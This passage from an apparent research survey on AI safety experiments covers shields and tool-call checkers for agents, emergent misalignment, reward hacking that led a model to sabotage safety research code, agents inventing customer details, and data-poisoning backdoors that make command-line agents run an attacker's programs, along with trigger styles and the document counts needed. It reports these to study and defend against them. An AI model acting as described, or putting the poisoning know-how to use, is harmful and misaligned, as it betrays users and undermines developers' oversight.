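*SGPC* (2026), one of the newest comparisons, also tests limits of 15 and 5, with 500 episodes per method. It reports the mean and standard deviation of the results, which do not give the share of episodes that broke the limit. An operator would need to know that share.

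### Prices, constraints and shields on the same tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares a shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for constraint violations to PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The shield learns from experience to predict how the machine will move and how uncertain each prediction is. Like the monitor in the Simplex architecture, it allows an action only if a backup controller could recover from every outcome in the predicted range.

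The experiments covered ten simulated tasks. The table gives the average reward at the end of training for four of them, followed by the share of runs without a violation.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart moving at a target speed | 31 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
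| Steer round a badly placed obstacle | 23 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Reach a target within a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.9 (97%) | 22.9 (0%) |

By the end of training, the shielded system had no violations in any of the ten tasks. CPO matched that in two tasks and was safe in 90% to 99.5% of runs in the others. PPO-Lagrangian had no violations in one task and was unsafe on every run in four. Staying safe greatly reduced reward in the pole task, where the shielded system earned about a fifth as much as CPO. It did not reduce reward in the speed-limit task, where PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit on every run without earning more.

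The researchers gave the shield a backup controller and a verified safe region, which was an advantage over CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, since those started with no knowledge of the machine. The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before its predictions were accurate. As in the earlier shielding experiments, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield after training.

A policy can also get a perfect safety score without doing anything useful. In a task with a hopping robot, the shield replaced the learned policy's action with the backup controller's at every step, and the robot stayed upright and earned 1,000 points. Experiments on shields therefore need to report how often the shield overrides the policy.

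In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer a simulated particle past obstacles and examined the best five. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a verifier, which searches mathematically for inputs that cause unsafe actions, found such inputs for all of them. In a further test, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%, low enough that 100 trials often produce no collision. A shield removed the collisions by overriding 5% to 11% of actions, but made the computation 31 to 40 times slower. Corsi and colleagues propose running the shield only in the parts of the input space where the verifier has not proved the policy safe.

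All these comparisons took place in simulation. Of the physical tests described earlier, the F-16 flights tested only a filter on a pilot's commands, and the miniature drone experiment tested only constrained training. These tests show that both approaches can work on real machines, but not which works better.

### Harms that nobody listed

Every method so far needs someone to write down what counts as a violation. A drone trained to avoid people and buildings may still flatten a flower bed with the air from its propellers, because no one listed flower damage as a violation. Researchers call such unlisted damage a side effect.

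Kushwaha and colleagues name two benchmarks that test for side effects, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife. In one of the gridworld tasks, a box blocks the way to the goal, and taking the shortest route pushes it into a corner where it can't be moved. The reward doesn't account for the box, so ordinary training favours that route. SafeLife uses larger grids filled with patterns that grow and change, and the system can destroy existing patterns while doing its task.

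Researchers have proposed two general penalties that do not require a list of harms:

- **Relative reachability** penalises a system for cutting off situations that it could still have reached if it had done nothing. Crushing the flower bed brings a penalty, because no later action by the drone can restore it. Pushing open a gate that the drone can close again does not.
- **Attainable utility** gives the system some extra goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. The penalty for action a in state s is the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| over the extra goals. Here Qᵢ is the best score the system could expect on goal i after taking the action, or after doing nothing. It counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages a system from acquiring abilities that its task does not need.

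In small grid worlds, both penalties have led systems to take the longer route that leaves the box movable. The attainable utility penalty has also reduced damage in SafeLife. These results are weak evidence that the penalties would work for a drone, which would have to estimate the effects of its actions on a real garden.

With both penalties, engineers again have to choose the size. Delivering a parcel also changes the world, so too large a penalty would keep the drone in its depot. They also work only if the system represents the thing it might damage. If the drone's vision model labels flower beds and lawns as the same kind of ground, neither penalty counts flattened flowers as a change.

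### Checking the actions of software agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "cancel this booking" or "release the parcel". A checker between the agent and its tools can compare each call with a written policy and block those that break it. The checker resembles a shield, but it usually has no environment model, so it checks each call without predicting what might follow. The experiments here cover agents' own mistakes and unsafe user requests, not instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads.

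*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules that constrain agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, which can be to stop, ask the user, make the model reconsider or carry out a preset action. For example, a rule can make an agent ask the user before transferring money to anyone who is not a family member. Each check takes milliseconds.

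Using rules that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, the checker caught more than 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run. Rules also cut the share of hazardous instructions that a simulated household robot carried out from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero in all ten types. The share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results do not show how the rules would handle a hazard nobody had described.

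### Who writes the rules

Writing rules by hand takes expert time, so Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write them from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards. They kept simulated cars within the law in five of eight scenarios, compared with all eight for the handwritten rules.

A formal rule can be grammatically valid but have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which models translated plain English into a formal planning language. About 96% of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 25% of those from GPT-4o, and 34% from the best specially trained model, had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a checker could still enforce a wrong rule perfectly and the operator could trust it.

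In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent reads anything else, so later material cannot influence the rules. When the checker blocks a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can correct itself without involving the user. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines checks written in ordinary code with a second model, whose confidence in an action must be high enough before the action goes ahead. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a model to compare the whole conversation with the written policy and a chart of the permitted steps, so that it can guide the agent as well as block it.

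### How much useful work survives

Blocking some of an agent's actions can help it complete more tasks correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline service desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the agent's failures, the booking records ended up wrong without any error message. The researchers added four checks in ordinary code that compare each proposed change with the database. For GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in an experiment that was not repeated.

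Checks on the database also worked in a task where the customer lied to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent with checks handled the request correctly in all 16 runs, while versions without them did so at most once in 16.

The rules varied widely in accuracy. All 161 calls that the cancellation rule blocked were real violations, but only two of the 42 that the baggage rule blocked were. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, where correct completions fell slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%. They wrote the rules and measured the gains on the same airline tasks, so gains on new tasks might be smaller.

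An agent may also fail to recover after a block. In one airline task, an agent kept hitting the same check and failed all five attempts. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with two small open models at simulated airline and shop service desks. The study added a planning step and a language model that checked each action against the policy. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but the agents completed at most 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. With the extra steps, the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

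The checker did not cause that low figure, since without it the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks within the rules and had similar overall success rates. With or without the checker, most of their apparent successes broke the policy, often because the agent invented a customer's identity details instead of asking for them. One model did this in 94% of its shop conversations, so the checker must have missed many cases despite its high interception rate. Sah and colleagues propose checking in code that every identifier came from an earlier tool result, but they did not test this.

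Agents may complete more of their work when they are warned than when they are blocked. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which uses earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state and intervenes when the probability gets too high. In household tasks it cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of tasks. In their review, Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The percentages in these experiments could change a great deal with other models or tasks.

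### What remains unproved for end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving model learns to turn camera images and other inputs into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. Enforcing a rule such as "keep three metres from pedestrians" requires a measured distance, which the model may never calculate explicitly. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a separate detector for each such concept introduces new errors. Many current models do produce maps and object positions along the way, but a safety filter that uses them can share the model's mistakes.

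*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes gaps in how these models are tested. The simplest tests compare the model's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. They cannot show whether the model would recover from its own errors, because the recorded car never follows the model's plan. Some newer tests score the plan for safety and progress, but the other road users still do not react to it. In a full simulation, other road users react and the model's errors affect what happens next, but the result depends on how closely the simulator resembles real roads. Models can rank differently on different tests. The paper lists safety assurance during driving as an open problem.

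Kapoor and colleagues suggest a monitor that needs no separate detectors. An image model converts each camera view into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how close that list is to those of reference pictures, such as one of a robot too near an obstacle. Engineers use example scenes to set the distance that triggers an alarm, which gives a statistical guarantee on the monitor's reliability. In simulated robot tasks, the monitor mostly gave the same results as rules that used the true positions of objects. The guarantee depends on new scenes resembling the examples, so an unfamiliar road or a deliberately altered image could invalidate it.

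## Experiments on training data

The experiments on enforcing constraints used training data that the researchers trusted. Data can also push a system's behaviour in directions that nobody intended, even without an attacker. Most experiments on this use language models, such as the one a delivery company might use to read customers' notes and dispatch its drones. Developers first pretrain these models to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, usually by combining fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check.

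### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, the assistant wrote code with a security hole and did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice, and some called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

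The cause seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant, because the same code caused almost no misalignment when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The effect can also stay hidden. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

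Other groups have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore normal behaviour, but a developer would have to notice the problem before applying this fix.

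Reinforcement learning can have the same effect when the tasks reward cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to fool automatic grading, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of tests. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model went on cheating, which fits the result for the security class.

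A delivery company could run into this problem by fine-tuning its dispatch agent on old chat logs in which hurried staff misled customers about delays. The experiments suggest that the agent might become less trustworthy on other subjects too, so the company would have to test it on more than delays.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Reading the training examples does not always reveal what a model will learn from them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every output that was not a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning.

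Number sequences transmitted misalignment in the same way. The researchers made a model misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while models fine-tuned on numbers from ordinary models almost never did.

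The transfer generally failed when the two models had different origins, and the mathematics explains why. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher's training then moves its weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A small training step of size α that makes the student copy the teacher changes the student's weights by

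αJᵀJd

The component of this change along d is proportional to ‖Jd‖², which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input, including one about numbers, therefore either moves the student towards the teacher's weights along d or leaves its position along d unchanged. The argument applies to one small step and does not establish how strong a trait will become, so the evidence for large effects comes from the experiments.

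Developers who generate training examples with a model should record which model they used. If that model later turns out to be misaligned or backdoored, examples that look harmless may have passed the problem on to other models in the same family.

### Choosing what the model reads

Developers can also select data to make a model safer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about dangerous biology. The models performed as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also strongly resisted further training on the missing material, through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added in post-training failed after less than a tenth as much training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

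*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined data filtering with rewriting harmful text into educational form and adding examples of refusals. The attack success rate on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of text about AI systems in its models' training data. Extra documents about AI behaving well cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about AI behaving badly raised it. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

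Removing toxic text from training data is not always the best choice. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues mixed posts from the forum 4chan into the pretraining data of small models. The models wrote more toxic text at first, but their internal representation of toxicity became clearer, which made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

All these methods change a model's general character by selecting among a very large number of documents. A backdoor is harder to filter out, because a few hundred documents may be enough to plant one.

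### What 250 documents can do

An attacker can publish text on the web and wait for developers to collect it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Large models would then be safer, because poisoning them would take more documents. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

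The institute, a UK government body, tested the assumption with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and trained each version three times with different random seeds, giving 72 models.

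The researchers chose a harmless target behaviour, in which the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among at each point. They counted the attack as a success when perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, a rise at which the text was noticeably degraded.

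The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after processing a similar number of planted documents.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack success rate depended mostly on how many planted examples the model had read. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain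 number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate of the language-switching backdoor fell slowly from near 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

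The researchers repeated the experiment in fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, mixing poisoned examples into clean data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, and the model behaved normally when the trigger was absent. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public interface.

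The pretraining experiments stopped before post-training, so they do not show that a backdoor planted on the web would survive in a finished assistant. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents to teach.

### A backdoor that survives into an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was planted. They then put each model through full, clean post-training (fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning) to make it a command-line agent, which works by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would let the attacker run programs of their choice on the user's machine.

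The researchers tested two types of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker must put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was ordinary text of a kind already found on the target's computers, so the attacker does not have to do anything after training. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command at least once.

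| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts suits cases where an attacker can try many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)³². If all prompts are equally vulnerable, a result of 92.7% corresponds to a q of about 8%, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. If some prompts are more vulnerable than others, the average q is higher than these figures.

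The backdoor barely showed after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It emerged during fine-tuning and hardly changed in the later stages. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when given the attack prompts without the trigger. Models trained without poison never issued it. The poisoned models also had normal scores on general tests. At the largest size, they scored 58.5% and the clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the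 time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent, and produced exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the planted documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, while others were ordinary prose that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack succeeded on the largest agent 3.2% of the time using the imitation conversations and 92.7% using the prose. This makes filtering harder, since conversation formatting is easier to search for than a false statement in an ordinary-looking document.

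Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, so their results do not show whether an attacker could teach an agent to adapt its sabotage to each situation, for example by hiding a different flaw in every program it writes. Their largest model was also small by current standards. The success rate rose with model size in every version of the experiment and showed no sign of levelling off, which gives some reason to expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but confirming this would require much more expensive training runs.

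### Whether planted text reaches the training data

Both experiments put the planted documents directly into the training data. A real attacker's text would first have to get past the software that collects and cleans web data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would get through. They inserted the text into stored copies of real web pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through cleaning software that developers use.

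They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers detected comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl. Text extraction kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the detection, extraction and filtering rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%.

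At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the final data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also point out that 0.13% of a crawl is more than the whole of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in one open training set. An attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

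The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes the attacker's text would appear on every page with a comment system, but login requirements and moderators would block some of it. An attacker who chose pages carefully could do better than the average.

Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but that text does not reach the training data because the extraction software does not collect it. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed planted text meant to cause gibberish, the behaviour in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

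Graf and colleagues also pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens came from planted comments favouring one company over a competitor. The models then leaned towards that company in statements they had not seen in training. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

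### Count or share

Adding clean training data makes an attack harder if success depends on the share of planted documents, but not if it depends on their number. Souly and colleagues give the strongest evidence that success depends on the number, because they kept it fixed while varying the amount of clean data more than twentyfold. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

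The results of Hu and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations, because all their models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the count and the share were the same at every model size. The results do show that a larger model is easier to backdoor with the same data, as the explanation from Souly and colleagues requires. When Hu and colleagues lowered the share for the largest model with the rare-string trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% at a share of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% at 0.0005%. The rise is probably noise, since they trained only one model at each share.

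That smallest share was 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Their attack worked at every model size, while the attack on the agent succeeded on 1.4% of prompts after 32 attempts. The two attacks targeted different behaviours, and only the agent had gone through post-training, so no single number of documents is enough for every attack.

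The bias experiments suggest that the effect depends on the share of planted tokens rather than their number. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a fixed share their largest model read 20 times as many planted tokens as their smallest. If the number alone mattered, the bias before fine-tuning should have grown with model size, but it stayed roughly the same, particularly at the higher shares. The effect may already have reached its maximum in the small models, in which case the comparison would not be evidence against Souly and colleagues.

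Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, approached the question through mathematics. They studied how much a model's predictions on clean text get worse when a share ε of the training data is corrupt. In their own training runs, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Simple theory predicts a = 2. Corrupt data moves the weights away from their best values by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so something in that theory must fail.

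Their explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of what a model learns. A training method that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out corrupt data but also loses useful information, and the best compromise between the two changes the exponent. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues could solve exactly, a number q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent then depends on the ratio of parameters to training examples:

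- With a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, a = q/(q + 2).
- When examples far outnumber parameters, a = 2 − 2/q.

If q is 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the corrupt share tenfold would then reduce the damage by a factor of about 5 with a fixed ratio, about 32 with plentiful data, and 100 under the simple theory. Developers who keep the number of tokens per parameter constant are closer to the fixed-ratio case, in which even a small corrupt share does noticeable damage.

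In the simplified model, the average number of corrupt examples that affect each parameter equals the total number of corrupt examples divided by the number of parameters. A fixed 250 documents would therefore be spread more thinly as models grew, and would hardly reduce general quality. A backdoor requires the model to learn only one association, so this dilution might not weaken it. That could explain why general damage depends on the share of training data that is corrupt, while a simple backdoor depends on the number of corrupt documents. This is a conjecture, because Halder and colleagues measured the loss of general quality and did not test backdoors.

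While this question remains open, it is prudent for defenders to plan for a fixed number of poisoned documents, as the poisoning certificates described earlier do. Imperfect filters still help then. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the final data, a filter that catches 90% of such documents forces the attacker to get 2,500 past the earlier stages, and a filter that catches 99% raises that to 25,000.

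### Poison in post-training data

Post-training data sets are much smaller than a web crawl, and developers often choose them with more care. But some come from outside contractors or public collections, and a company that builds on a downloaded model inherits whatever the model's maker trained into it. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned on behalf of Microsoft's security researchers that poisoned data sets and poisoned saved copies of models can both make coding agents run an attacker's programs.

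*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when 2% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 90% with the trigger and stayed near zero without it. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, researchers planted another backdoor with as few as 90 examples, few enough to go unnoticed in a data set written by many volunteers or contractors.

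Coding agents may need more poisoned data. In the *Kerkoporta* (2026) experiments, agents learned the planted behaviour on tasks like those in the poisoned data even when the poisoned share was low, but the behaviour often failed to transfer to unfamiliar tasks unless the share was higher. It also transferred only when the agent's written reasoning acknowledged the trigger and what it called for, which would be visible to anyone who reads that reasoning. The poisoned fine-tuning made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, but later reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss and kept the backdoor, so a company that checked only the finished agent's performance would have seen little wrong.

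Whether later clean training removes a planted behaviour depends on the experiment:

| Experiment | Where the poison was | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | More pretraining | A slowly falling success rate |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.7% success at the largest size with the ordinary-text trigger |
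| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | About 40% of the bias in the smallest model, under 15% in larger ones |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) | Fine-tuning | Preference training | No measurable backdoor |
| *Kerkoporta* | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | The backdoor |
| Help Net Security | Fine-tuning | Retraining on an unrelated task | About 40% success |

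The experiments differ too much for the table to show why some backdoors lasted. One plausible explanation is that clean training weakens a behaviour when the training examples directly contradict that behaviour. The preference data used by Hu and colleagues concerned harmless conversation and contained little that would make the agent unlearn a command, whereas a bias in a model's writing is closer to what chat fine-tuning changes. Testing this would require planting the same behaviour in the same model and changing only the later training.

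The delivery company needs to know whether fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own clean records would remove a backdoor. The closest match is the retraining that Help Net Security describes, after which the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

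## Experiments on altered inputs

An attacker who cannot reach a system's training data can still alter its inputs after training. For the delivery drone, the attacker could doctor the scene in front of the camera, falsify a sensor reading or hide an instruction in a customer's note.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers give wrong answers by changing pictures so slightly that people saw no difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The same picture often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different data, so attackers may not need a copy of the model they are targeting.

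In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign instead of altering an image file. A road-sign classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory picture and in about 85% of video frames filmed from a moving car. The researchers tested the classifier alone, not as part of a driverless car, so the test does not show that such a car would have failed to stop.

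### Why small changes work

A simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "person" if the total is above zero. Suppose all the weights have the same size, w. If an attacker changes each of the n pixel values by one level, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by nw. Random changes of one level mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about w√n.

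For a colour picture with 150,000 values, a deliberate change has √150,000, or nearly 390, times the effect of a random change of the same size. Random noise would have to move every value by about 390 levels to match a deliberate change of one level, but the scale has only 256 levels. Many deep networks, though not simple sums, behave almost like them when the input changes only slightly.

Another explanation is that networks learn any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people ignore. A small change can erase such a pattern or imitate one from another category. This would also explain why protected models tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures, since they no longer use some patterns that usually help.

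### Training against the worst change

The standard defence is adversarial training, which solves one problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The inner problem is to find the change δ that increases the loss the most without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.

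Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses a short search. The common methods that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares take ten search steps per picture. Each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much in total. The loss is also an imperfect stand-in for wrong labels, because the change with the largest loss does not always produce one. The same work attributes its own method's strength to a stand-in that tracks wrong labels more closely.

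RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. One of its main tests uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. An ordinary model that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly scores 0.0% under attack, while an adversarially trained model from 2018 scores 44.04%. In April 2026 the leader was a model from 2024 that scored 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered pictures. It was trained on 300 million artificial pictures in addition to the standard 50,000.

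These scores are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. RobustBench first runs a standard set of four attacks, then records any lower score from a more suitable attack. This reduced one model's score from 75.28% to 73.10% and another's from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures. In four tests, 90 robust models could be compared with ordinary models of exactly the same design, and they scored on average 4 to 14 percentage points lower, depending on the test. On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 73% on unaltered pictures and 47% under attack, although the attacker could change each pixel value by only 4 levels. A drone operator would have to decide whether protection against rare attacks is worth overlooking more people in normal use.

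The scores also apply only to changes within the stated size. Like the smoothing certificates described earlier, they say nothing about a sticker.

### A Go program that lost to weak players

In the board game Go, an attacker can influence a program only by making legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far above human level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won by getting KataGo to misjudge ring-shaped groups of stones, even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The opponent was a poor player, and according to the project's page *Human games*, a novice on the team beat it convincingly.

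Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For each defence, they trained new opponents that could query the defended program but had no access to its weights.

KataGo's developer had already tried one defence, starting some practice games (at most a few tenths of a percent) from positions that showed the weakness. The retrained program stopped losing to the original opponent. But after further training, new versions of that opponent won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network and 56% against its May 2024 network, which was examining 65,536 positions per move. Another opponent found a weakness unrelated to rings and beat the December network in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after using 6% as much computing as the network's training.

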